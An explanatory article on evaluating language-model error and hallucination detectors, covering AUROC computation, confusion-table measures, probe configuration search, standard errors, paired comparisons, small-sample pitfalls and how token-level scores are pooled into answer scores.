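# Evaluating error detectors with AUROC: aggregated scores, best-configuration reporting and precision at fixed recall

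## What an error detector is and how its mistakes are counted

An error detector scores each answer an AI model gives, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so operators want another way to tell them apart. With a good score, they can withhold doubtful answers, send them to a human or have the model try again. Most research on the subject is called hallucination detection, and in practice a hallucination is usually an answer that doesn't match a reference answer.

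Researchers compare detectors mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores higher than a randomly drawn correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scoring gives 0.5.

### Answers, labels and scores

An evaluation starts with questions that have reference answers. The model under study answers them, and a grader compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The detector then scores each answer without access to the label or the reference. Wrong answers count as positives, because the detector is supposed to find them, and correct answers count as negatives.

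Answers can be graded wrongly, in which case even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in five languages and, for short factual questions, marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of characters. A manual check of 750 answers found that this rule was right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and dropped the abstentions.

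A detector can also be very good at detecting something other than the errors it is meant to catch. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained small classifiers on the models' internal numbers to pick out the corrupted problems. The classifiers had an AUROC above 0.98 on this task for all five model variants, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer was wrong.

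### The main kinds of detector

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The detectors that need the least computation use these probabilities directly. Suppose the tokens in a three-token answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, where a larger value means a less likely token. The mean of the three is 0.34 and the maximum is 0.69. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean and the maximum as separate detectors. Perplexity, a common baseline, is the exponential of the mean.

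Agreement methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the main one. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The extra answers take time to generate. On a small Llama model, Li and colleagues needed about 435 seconds per 100 examples for a simple comparison with five extra answers, against 4.5 seconds for perplexity. These methods also fail when a model repeats a mistake. Lawal and colleagues showed a model an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and it answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT gave this wrong answer a score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which ranks it among the answers least likely to be wrong.

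A second model can also serve as a judge. It reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict, but unlike the grader that produces the labels, it has no reference answer. Many judges return only yes or no, which lowers their score on a ranking measure because all the flagged items tie. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four such judges with TokenHD-8B, a detector that gives every token a graded score. On four mathematics benchmarks, TokenHD-8B had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.09 above that of the best judge, and the paper attributes this at least partly to the graded scores. In self-evaluation, a variant that needs no second model, the model grades its own answer.

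A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations at one layer. It needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most models that companies offer only through an interface.

### Why one probe method yields many configurations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes a revised list to the next layer. These lists are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a 20-token answer produces 640 lists, or about 2.6 million numbers.

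The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes one list per answer, so somebody has to choose a layer and a token aggregation, the rule that turns 20 lists into one. Common rules take the last token, the first generated token, the mean over tokens or the maximum. Combining 32 layers with four rules gives 128 different probes, and a paper might describe any of them by the same name.

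A configuration is one full set of such choices. Goel and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, including the input layer below the first, with each of two aggregations. This gave 66 probes for Llama-3.1-8B, and they kept the one with the highest AUROC. Trying several types of classifier multiplies the count further. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), a study of a related signal, tries logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. Using three classifiers on the grid above would raise the number of configurations from 128 to 384.

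Searching the grid is optional, and Lawal and colleagues simply used the middle layer of each model. Whether a result came from a search matters when reading it, because the best of 128 scores tends to overstate how well the detector works.

### Counting mistakes at one threshold

To act on a score, an operator picks a threshold and flags every answer above it. Take 200 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a made-up detector that flags 65:

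| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 120 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

This is a confusion table. The 35 are true positives, the 30 false positives, the 15 false negatives and the 120 true negatives. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong answers / all answers | 50/200 = 25% |
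| Recall (true positive rate) | flagged wrong answers / all wrong answers | 35/50 = 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged correct answers / all correct answers | 30/150 = 20% |
| Precision | flagged wrong answers / all flagged answers | 35/65 = 54% |
| Accuracy | (flagged wrong + unflagged correct) / all answers | 155/200 = 77.5% |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the same 30 false alarms. Those 30 are a fifth of the correct answers but nearly half of the answers flagged for review.

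All of these except the error rate change with the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold until the detector flags 45 of the wrong answers and 75 of the correct ones, recall rises to 90%, the FPR rises to 50% and precision drops to 37.5%. A single set of these figures therefore describes only one of the detector's many operating points. An operating point is a threshold together with the recall, FPR and precision it gives.

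Accuracy is a poor summary of a detector's performance. In the example, a detector that flags nothing is right about the 150 correct answers and scores 75%, only 2.5 points below the real one. The problem is worse when errors are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the real detector still has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%, it flags 7 wrong answers and 198 correct ones. Its accuracy is then 79.9%, while flagging nothing scores 99%. Google uses the same 1% case in its online machine learning course to warn against accuracy on imbalanced data.

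A detector can also reach high accuracy by flagging every answer when the model is nearly always wrong. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a test of detectors on small models, Llama-3.2-3B got 6% of 200 trivia questions right and Qwen2.5-3B got 2.5%. Flagging every answer would have been 94% accurate for Llama and 97.5% accurate for Qwen.

That paper also treats correct answers as the positive class, the reverse of the convention here. Reversing both the labels and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but changes precision and recall, so a reader comparing papers has to check which class each one treats as positive.

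### Training, validation and test data

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred labelled answers perfectly and still fail on new ones. Evaluators therefore split their labelled answers into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set. After training, they use the validation set to choose between probes, for example by layer, aggregation or threshold. They then report the score on the test set, which is a fair estimate of performance on new answers only if the test data played no part in the earlier steps.

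Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test portions, with the same share of wrong answers in each. The test portion has 1,964 answers for the trivia dataset TriviaQA but only 33 for the programming dataset HumanEval. Datta and colleagues use an 80/20 split with no validation portion. This is defensible for their main setup because they took the layer and token position from earlier work and so had less to choose. Detectors that need no training, such as perplexity, still need validation data if someone picks a threshold or an aggregation for them.

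Random splitting is not always enough, because related examples can end up in both the training and test sets. The endoscopy dataset has 12 questions about each image, and if some were used for training and others for testing, a probe could benefit from having trained on the same image. Lawal and colleagues kept all 12 together when they split their training data for cross-validation, in which each portion is held out in turn. Goel and colleagues had a similar concern about arithmetic problems built from shared templates, so they reran their evaluation with whole problems held out. The probes still detected the planted errors.

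### AUROC as the usual headline figure

Li and colleagues call AUROC their primary metric, and it is the only measure of detection quality in their result tables, although an appendix also names the area under the precision-recall curve and the false positive rate at 95% recall. Their figures give an idea of the usual range. These are averages over the benchmark's datasets, in percent, for one detector of each kind (self-evaluation stands in for the judge):

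| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (token probability) | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version (agreement) | 71.9 | 59.3 |
| Self-evaluation | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 78.4 | 75.7 |

The probe ranks first on both models. Self-evaluation moves from last place to second when the model changes, so the ranking on one model is weak evidence of the ranking on another.

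Researchers give similar reasons for using AUROC. It needs no threshold, so two groups can compare detectors without first agreeing on how many answers to flag. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites this and calls the measure appropriate for imbalanced data. Datta and colleagues also chose it because it is robust to imbalance. In their data, Mistral-7B named 69% of capitals correctly in English and only about 14% in Urdu, so the error rate rose from 31% to about 86%. The detector's accuracy would have reflected both that shift and any change in the detector itself. The AUROC of their probe fell from 82 to about 71, and the changed proportions alone can't explain that drop.

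AUROC is robust to the error rate because it depends only on recall and the FPR. Recall is calculated from the wrong answers and the FPR from the correct ones, so adding more correct answers of the same kind barely changes either. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, does change with the error rate. In the endoscopy benchmark, a method called RadFlag reached 73% on this measure for the model MedGemma-4B, but random scores would have got about 76.5%, because 76.5% of that model's answers were wrong. RadFlag's AUROC of 37% shows directly that it ranked answers worse than chance. Lawal and colleagues report both measures and make AUROC primary because it is less sensitive to the error rate.

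Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which tries to find the exact tokens where a hallucination begins, uses the area under the precision-recall curve as its main metric, arguing that AUROC can be too optimistic when the classes are imbalanced. One of its baselines has an AUROC of 0.900 and a precision-recall area of 0.330. Both are well above chance, which for the precision-recall area is 0.024, the share of tokens that are positive. The two figures differ so much because precision depends on how rare the positives are. Among 1,000 such tokens, about 24 are positive, and a false positive rate of 10% produces about 98 false alarms, four times the number of positives.

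## Computing AUROC and its margin of error

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. ROC curves were first used to detect radar signals and later spread to psychology and radiology, according to *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for ROC analysis.

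### Drawing the curve from ten answers

Suppose a detector has scored ten answers. The four wrong ones got 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six correct ones got 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so recall and FPR are both zero. As the threshold drops, each wrong answer flagged adds 1/4 to recall, and each correct answer flagged adds 1/6 to the FPR.

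| Flag scores of at least | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each wrong answer moves the curve up, and each correct answer moves it right. A wrong and a correct answer both score 0.3, so at that score the curve moves up and right along a sloping line. A perfect detector's curve rises to the top before it moves right. Random scores give a curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

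The area under the curve is the total area of six columns, each 1/6 wide. Their heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1, where 0.875 is the average height of the curve's sloping stretch. The heights add up to 4.875, so the area is 4.875/6 = 0.8125.

Counting pairs gives the same number without a graph. Four wrong and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answers scored 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six correct ones, which gives 12 points. The one scored 0.6 outscores five, which adds 5. The one scored 0.3 outscores two and ties with one, which adds 2.5 because a tie counts half. The total is 19.5 out of 24, or 0.8125.

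### Why the area is a probability

The two methods agree because each column of the graph represents one correct answer, and its height is the share of wrong answers that outrank that answer. For example, two of the four wrong answers outrank the correct answer scored 0.7, so the first column is 0.50 high. Averaging the column heights therefore gives the same result as averaging over all the pairs, whatever the scores are.

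The usual reference for this is a paper for radiologists, *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982). It combines two older results. Psychologists had shown that the area equals the chance of picking the right item from a pair, and Donald Bamber had connected that chance to the Wilcoxon statistic, which is used to test whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. The paper illustrates the link with CT images of 109 patients, which a reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases form 2,958 pairs. The share of pairs in which the abnormal case was rated higher, with ties counted as half, was 0.893, the same as the area under the curve.

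The Wilcoxon method is also the fast way to compute AUROC, because it needs only a sorted list of scores. The ten answers get ranks from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest, and the two tied answers get 3.5 each. The wrong answers have ranks 10, 9, 7 and 3.5, which add up to 29.5. Subtracting the lowest total that four answers can have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, leaves 19.5. This is the number of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with the tied pair counted as half.

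### What changes AUROC and what doesn't

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this among the properties that made the measure popular. For example, perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability, so the two always have the same AUROC, and a paper that lists them as separate detectors has really tested only one. Because AUROC ignores everything but order, a score of 0.9 from a detector with a high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of error.

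AUROC also doesn't depend on the error rate, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If we duplicate each of the six correct answers above, the error rate falls from 40% to 25%, but the detector wins 39 of 48 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.8125. If we instead add six easy correct answers that each score 0.1, the error rate again falls to 25%, but AUROC rises to 0.906 because the new answers are easier to recognise as correct. Every wrong answer scores higher than all six of them, so the detector wins 43.5 of 48 pairs.

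An AUROC below 0.5 means correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Reversing the scores changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detection methods on four small models and judged that three of the methods tended to give correct answers the higher scores. On commonsense questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.30, so reversing its scores gave 0.70. Cherif's explanation is that small models tend to repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and to vary their phrasing when they are right.

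Reversal needs care, because anyone who chooses the direction after seeing the results can turn every AUROC below 0.5 into one above it. Reversing a method can also improve its AUROC on one subject but lower it overall. Cherif reversed a method that checks answers against retrieved documents, and its AUROC on science questions rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Over all 600 answers, however, the reversed method scored 0.454, so the original must have scored 0.546. Cherif advises checking a method's direction on labelled validation data before using it.

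### Why yes/no detectors score lower

A judge that answers only yes or no has a single operating point. Its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to that point and one from there to the top right corner. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the area is then:

AUROC = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

The formula can be proved by counting pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The judge wins a pair when it flags the wrong answer and passes the correct one, which happens with probability recall × (1 − FPR). It ties when it flags both or neither, and a tie counts as half a win. The detector in the earlier confusion table has a recall of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20, so it wins with probability 0.56 and ties with probability 0.38. Its AUROC is therefore 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75, which matches the formula.

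With this many ties, the AUROC depends heavily on how they are counted. Muschelli ran one yes/no example through several statistics packages. Most gave ties half credit and returned 0.604, but one Stata command gave them no credit and returned 0.364, so the same predictor looked better than chance in one program and worse in another. Muschelli leans towards the stricter rule, because the sloping lines suggest operating points that a yes/no predictor can't reach. The advantage of half credit is that random guessing scores 0.5 however many ties there are. Under the strict rule, a random yes/no guesser scores at most 0.25.

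Replacing graded scores with hard verdicts usually lowers AUROC, even with half credit for ties. If we keep only whether each of the ten answers scores at least 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the FPR is 0.17, so AUROC falls from 0.8125 to 0.79. With the cut at 0.3, it falls to 0.67. For the CT ratings, counting 4 and 5 as "abnormal" and the rest as "normal" lowers the area from 0.893 to 0.819, and no other cut does better. Using only five grades also lowers the area a little, since a smooth curve that Hanley and McNeil fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911.

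This handicap affects the comparison in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where the graded detector TokenHD-8B beat four judges on AUROC. The test covered only tokens from incorrect solutions, and a judge's tokens got 1 inside a passage it had marked as wrong and 0 elsewhere. The paper also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, and on that measure the strongest judge, o4-mini, comes out ahead:

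| Benchmark | AUROC, TokenHD-8B | AUROC, o4-mini | F1, TokenHD-8B | F1, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 0.888 | 0.849 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| AIME-2024 | 0.874 | 0.788 | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.895 | 0.823 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| OlympiadBench-Math | 0.900 | 0.829 | 68.5 | 70.3 |

The paper defends the setup by arguing that graded output is a real capability that the judges lack. That is reasonable if the user wants to rank tokens by suspicion, but for someone who just wants the errors marked, the system with the higher AUROC is the wrong choice. The project could also have given the judges graded scores by running each one several times on a solution and averaging the verdicts, as it did to make its training labels. Another option, close to one that Muschelli suggests, is to set the graded detector's threshold so that its FPR matches the judge's and then compare recall.

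### The standard error

A second batch of answers from the same model would give a somewhat different AUROC. The standard error estimates how much the figure varies from batch to batch, and about 95% of batches land within two standard errors of the true value. Hanley and McNeil give a formula that needs only the AUROC, A, the number of wrong answers, w, and the number of correct answers, c:

SE² = (A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (c − 1)(Q2 − A²)) / (w × c)

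Q1 is the probability that two random wrong answers both outrank a random correct one. Q2 is the probability that one random wrong answer outranks two random correct ones. Both can be estimated from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut that assumes the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution:

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.70 from 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, Q1 is 0.538, Q2 is 0.576 and A² is 0.49. The three terms in the numerator are 0.21, 2.37 and 12.88, which add up to 15.47. Dividing by 7,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.045. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.61 to 0.79, which covers most of the averages in the OpenHalDet table of the previous section. With ten times the data, 500 wrong and 1,500 correct answers, the standard error shrinks by a factor of only about three, to about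 0.014, and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.73.

The standard error is 0.045 despite the 7,500 pairs because the pairs share answers. A single wrong answer with an unusually low score can put 150 pairs in the wrong order. About 100 pairs with no answers in common would give the same standard error.

For all but very small samples the formula comes close to a simpler one:

SE² ≈ (Q2 − A²) / w + (Q1 − A²) / c

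At an AUROC of 0.70, the variance is 0.086/w + 0.048/c. With 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, the wrong ones contribute 0.0017 and the correct ones 0.0003. Adding unlimited correct answers would lower the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.042, whereas adding 50 wrong answers would lower it to 0.035. When one class is much smaller than the other, the standard error depends largely on the size of the smaller class, and the total number of answers is a poor guide to it. If the model under study errs 1% of the time, an evaluator has to grade about 5,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones.

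### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

The difference between two detectors' AUROCs is harder to estimate precisely than a single AUROC. Suppose one detector has a true AUROC of 0.70 and another 0.75, and each is tested on its own set of answers. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, each set needs 652 wrong and 652 correct answers for an 80% chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference.

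Running both detectors on the same answers usually lowers the standard error of the gap between their AUROCs. A batch with unusually tricky errors then lowers both AUROCs, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. Suppose each detector's AUROC has a standard error of 0.045 and the gap is 0.06. On separate sets of answers, the standard error of the gap is 0.064, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On shared answers, if the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.029 and the gap is about two standard errors. Hanley and McNeil warn that their sample sizes don't apply to this paired case.

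DeLong's method, published in 1988, handles shared answers without assuming any shape for the score distributions. It first gives each wrong answer a value equal to the share of correct answers it outranks, and each correct answer a value equal to the share of wrong answers that outrank it. In the ten-answer example, the wrong answers have values of 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.42. The correct ones have 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1, the column heights from the graph. Both lists average 0.8125. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives the formula for a single detector, which divides the variance of each list by its length and adds the two results. Here that is 0.0758/4 + 0.0359/6 = 0.0249, and the standard error is the square root, 0.16. The 95% interval reaches down to 0.50, so ten answers are too few to rule out a useless detector.

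To compare two detectors, we compute these values for both, subtract one detector's value from the other's for each answer, and apply the same formula to the differences. The difference is zero for any answer on which the detectors agree, so the AUROC gap has a small standard error when the detectors rank most answers alike.

The paired bootstrap uses simulation to estimate the standard error of the gap between two detectors' AUROCs. In the version Robin and colleagues describe in their software, a dataset of 50 wrong and 150 correct answers is resampled by drawing 50 wrong and 150 correct ones at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The software computes both detectors' AUROCs on this resample and records the difference. After 2,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the recorded differences is the estimated standard error. Robin and colleagues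 found that the bootstrap and DeLong's method agree closely. DeLong's is faster, but the bootstrap also works for other measures, such as the area under part of the curve. If the data contain several answers to each question, the evaluator should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

Both methods assume that the detectors were fixed before the test. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, instead applied DeLong's test to cross-validated predictions, which depend on one another because the training sets overlap. They built pairs of models with equal expected performance, for which a valid test should produce a false positive 5% of the time. DeLong's test produced one 21% of the time after a single round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 rounds. Neither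 method corrects for the bias from picking the best of many configurations.

### When one class has only a few answers

Some published AUROCs are computed from very few answers of one class. The highest AUROC for a single domain in HalluScan is 0.932, for a method that measures agreement between repeated answers to commonsense questions. Only five of the 200 answers used to compute it were wrong. Cherif reports this count, urges caution, and gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.024.

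Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.079, more than three times as much. An interval of two standard errors either side of 0.932 would run from 0.78 to 1.09, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil advise against symmetric intervals in cases like this, because the estimates are skewed towards 0.5 when the true value is near 1.

The formula isn't reliable here either, because its shortcut for Q1 and Q2 assumes that the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones, and five scores are too few to check that. The opposite assumption would give a standard error of about 0.03.

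The bootstrap has a different weakness because it can only resample the same five wrong answers. If all five outranked every correct answer, every resample would give an AUROC of exactly 1 and the interval would have zero width. Drawing 10,000 resamples, as Cherif did, doesn't help. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of failure for F1. In simulations with 30 to 100 cases, about a tenth of them positive, 95% bootstrap intervals rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. The result may not carry over exactly to AUROC, but five positives is well within the simulated range of about three to ten.

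SmolLM2-1.7B gave all five wrong answers, and the other three models each got all 50 questions right. Among SmolLM2's answers, five wrong and 45 correct, the same method has an AUROC of 0.778, with a standard error of about 0.13 by the formula. AUROC is undefined for the other three models because they have no wrong answers to pair with correct ones. With six methods per model, that leaves 18 of the benchmark's 72 combinations without a value.

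Too few correct answers cause the same problem. On HalluScan's science questions, four models gave only 14 correct answers in total, or three to four per model. Cherif writes that the 93% error rate on these questions gives ample positives for robust discrimination, but it also leaves very few negatives. The benchmark's best result for a single model, 0.915, comes from these questions.

The trivia test in *Does the Ranking Hold?* has the same imbalance, with 12 correct answers out of 200 for one model and five for the other. The AUROCs, with their 95% bootstrap intervals, are:

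| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B (12 correct) | Qwen2.5-3B (5 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin (token probability) | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

With five correct answers, AUROC is the average of five values, one per correct answer. If one of those answers moved from the lowest score to the highest, AUROC would fall by 0.2, while the AUROCs of the four detectors on Qwen differ by less than 0.04. Grading errors matter as much. A grader that is wrong about 1% of the 200 answers gets two labels wrong, which could change the number of correct answers from five to seven or three.

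The data are too weak to support the paper's main conclusion, that the ranking of the detectors inverts between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The order on Qwen is close to arbitrary given those intervals, and with only four detectors, one in six random orderings would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower. The paper also concludes that simple word overlap is statistically indistinguishable from the sampling methods, which take more compute, because their intervals overlap. But all the detectors scored the same answers, so the difference between two detectors can be significant even when their intervals overlap. On Llama, word overlap leads semantic entropy by 0.145, and a paired bootstrap of that difference would be the right test.

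## Turning token scores into one score per answer

Many detectors produce a score for every token, but AUROC compares whole answers, so a rule has to turn the token scores into one number per answer. The choice of rule can change a detector's AUROC by tens of points. Some rules also give long answers higher scores even when the token scores are pure noise.

### The rules in use

In a made-up example, three answers have 40 tokens each, and each token's score is the negative logarithm of its probability. The first answer contains one wrong name, which scores 3.0 (a probability of 5%), and its other tokens score 0.1. The second is wrong throughout, and every token scores 0.4. The third is correct, but it contains one rare word, which scores 1.0, and its other tokens score 0.1.

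| Rule | Score of the answer | One wrong name | Doubt throughout | Correct, one rare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 6.9 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Mean | sum / n | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | highest s | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Top share | mean of the highest 10% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Lowest word pair | −log of the lowest mean probability of two neighbouring words | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
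| Last token | sₙ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ranking answers by the sum is equivalent to ranking them by the probability of the whole text, and ranking by the mean is equivalent to ranking by perplexity. The maximum is the score of the least likely token, so some papers call it minimum probability.

The mean works well for an answer in which the model is unsure throughout. It scores the answer with the wrong name only slightly higher than the correct answer, and ordinary variation in the other 39 tokens would easily hide that difference. The maximum detects the wrong name, but it ranks the answer that is wrong throughout below the correct one because none of its tokens has an especially high score.

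The top share is a compromise, and in this example it ranks both wrong answers above the correct one. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares its detector with HaMI, which applies this rule to the outputs of a small neural network. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the word-pair rule because the maximum reacts to rare but correct names and to words that the model splits in an unusual way. The rule averages the probabilities within each word, then over each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest result.

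The last token's probability is rarely useful, since that token may be just a full stop. But the token's activations also carry information from the earlier tokens, and many probes use them.

Evidence from individual tokens suggests that rules that pick out a few tokens are better than averages. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. They measured how well simple signals such as entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens) separate hallucinated tokens from the rest. The AUROC was close to 0.8 on all four models for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so even an average over only the hallucinated passage would mix one informative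 token with several that are nearly useless.

### Pooling before or after the probe

With a probe, the evaluator also has to choose between pooling the tokens' activations into a single vector and running the probe once, or running the probe on every token and pooling the scores.

For a linear probe, averaging the tokens' raw scores, before the probe converts them to values between 0 and 1, gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring them, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. For the maximum, the order matters. Suppose an answer has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are 1 and −1. The tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each activation first gives (3, 3), a combination that neither token had, and the probe scores it 0.

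In Fujikawa and Sato's detector, a small trained layer turns each token's activations into 256 features. The detector keeps each feature's highest value over all tokens, and a final linear layer scores the result. This is a form of learned pooling, since training determines which features are kept. If a feature is active on only one token in a hundred, the maximum keeps its full value, whereas the mean would divide it by a hundred.

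They tested the order of these steps on three models and four question sets. Extracting features before taking the maximum, instead of after, raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057. For the mean, the order changed AUROC by at most 0.002. The order also changed which rule usually did better. On raw activations, the mean beat the maximum in nine of the twelve comparisons, but on extracted features the maximum won all twelve. Readers of a paper that reports only "max pooling" therefore also need to know whether features were extracted before or after taking the maximum.

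### Why a maximum favours long answers

Suppose the token scores carry no information at all, so every token in every answer draws its score independently from the same distribution. Take a wrong answer with n tokens and a correct one with m tokens. The wrong answer has the higher maximum when the highest of all n + m scores belongs to it. Every token is equally likely to hold that top score, and n of them are in the wrong answer. Ignoring ties, this gives

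AUROC = n / (n + m)

If wrong answers have 200 tokens and correct ones have 100, AUROC is 200/300 = 0.67 even when the token scores carry no signal. This result depends only on the ratio of the lengths, not on the shape of the score distribution, so answers of 20 and 10 tokens also give 0.67. When lengths vary, AUROC is the average of n/(n + m) over all pairs of a wrong answer with n tokens and a correct answer with m tokens.

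Real token scores are not independent, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the effect. If scores came in runs of ten identical values, both counts would shrink by a factor of ten and their ratio would stay the same. The effect does weaken if some answers have higher scores than others on all their tokens, for instance because the question is hard.

The word-pair rule has nearly the same bias, because a longer answer has more pairs to take the lowest from. Averaging the top 10% of tokens avoids most of this bias, unlike averaging a fixed number such as the top five, because the number of tokens averaged grows with the length of the answer.

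### What happens with sums and means

Sums are more sensitive to length than maxima. If token scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected difference between the two sums is (n − m)μ, while the noise in that difference is only σ√(n + m). The AUROC of pure noise is then approximately

AUROC ≈ Φ( (n − m)μ / (σ√(n + m)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If μ and σ are equal, which is a reasonable guess for negative log-probabilities, answers of 20 and 10 tokens give Φ(1.83), or about 0.97. With 200 and 100 tokens the result is practically 1. The direction depends on the sign of μ. A probe's raw scores can be negative on average, in which case summing them makes long answers look more reliable.

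Averaging removes this effect, because the expected mean is μ for any length. The AUROC of pure noise is then close to 0.5. But the means of short answers still vary more. In the same example with μ = σ = 1, a threshold of 1.3 would flag about 17% of ten-token answers and well under 1% of hundred-token answers. This has little effect on AUROC, but nearly all the answers the operator reviews would be short.

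The bigger problem is that real token scores don't all have the same distribution. Suppose a model answers with a five-token name whose tokens have an average score of 0.5. If it puts the same name in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens score 0.02, the mean falls to 0.14, although its uncertainty about the name is unchanged. Dividing by length here overcorrects the bias against long answers and ends up favouring them.

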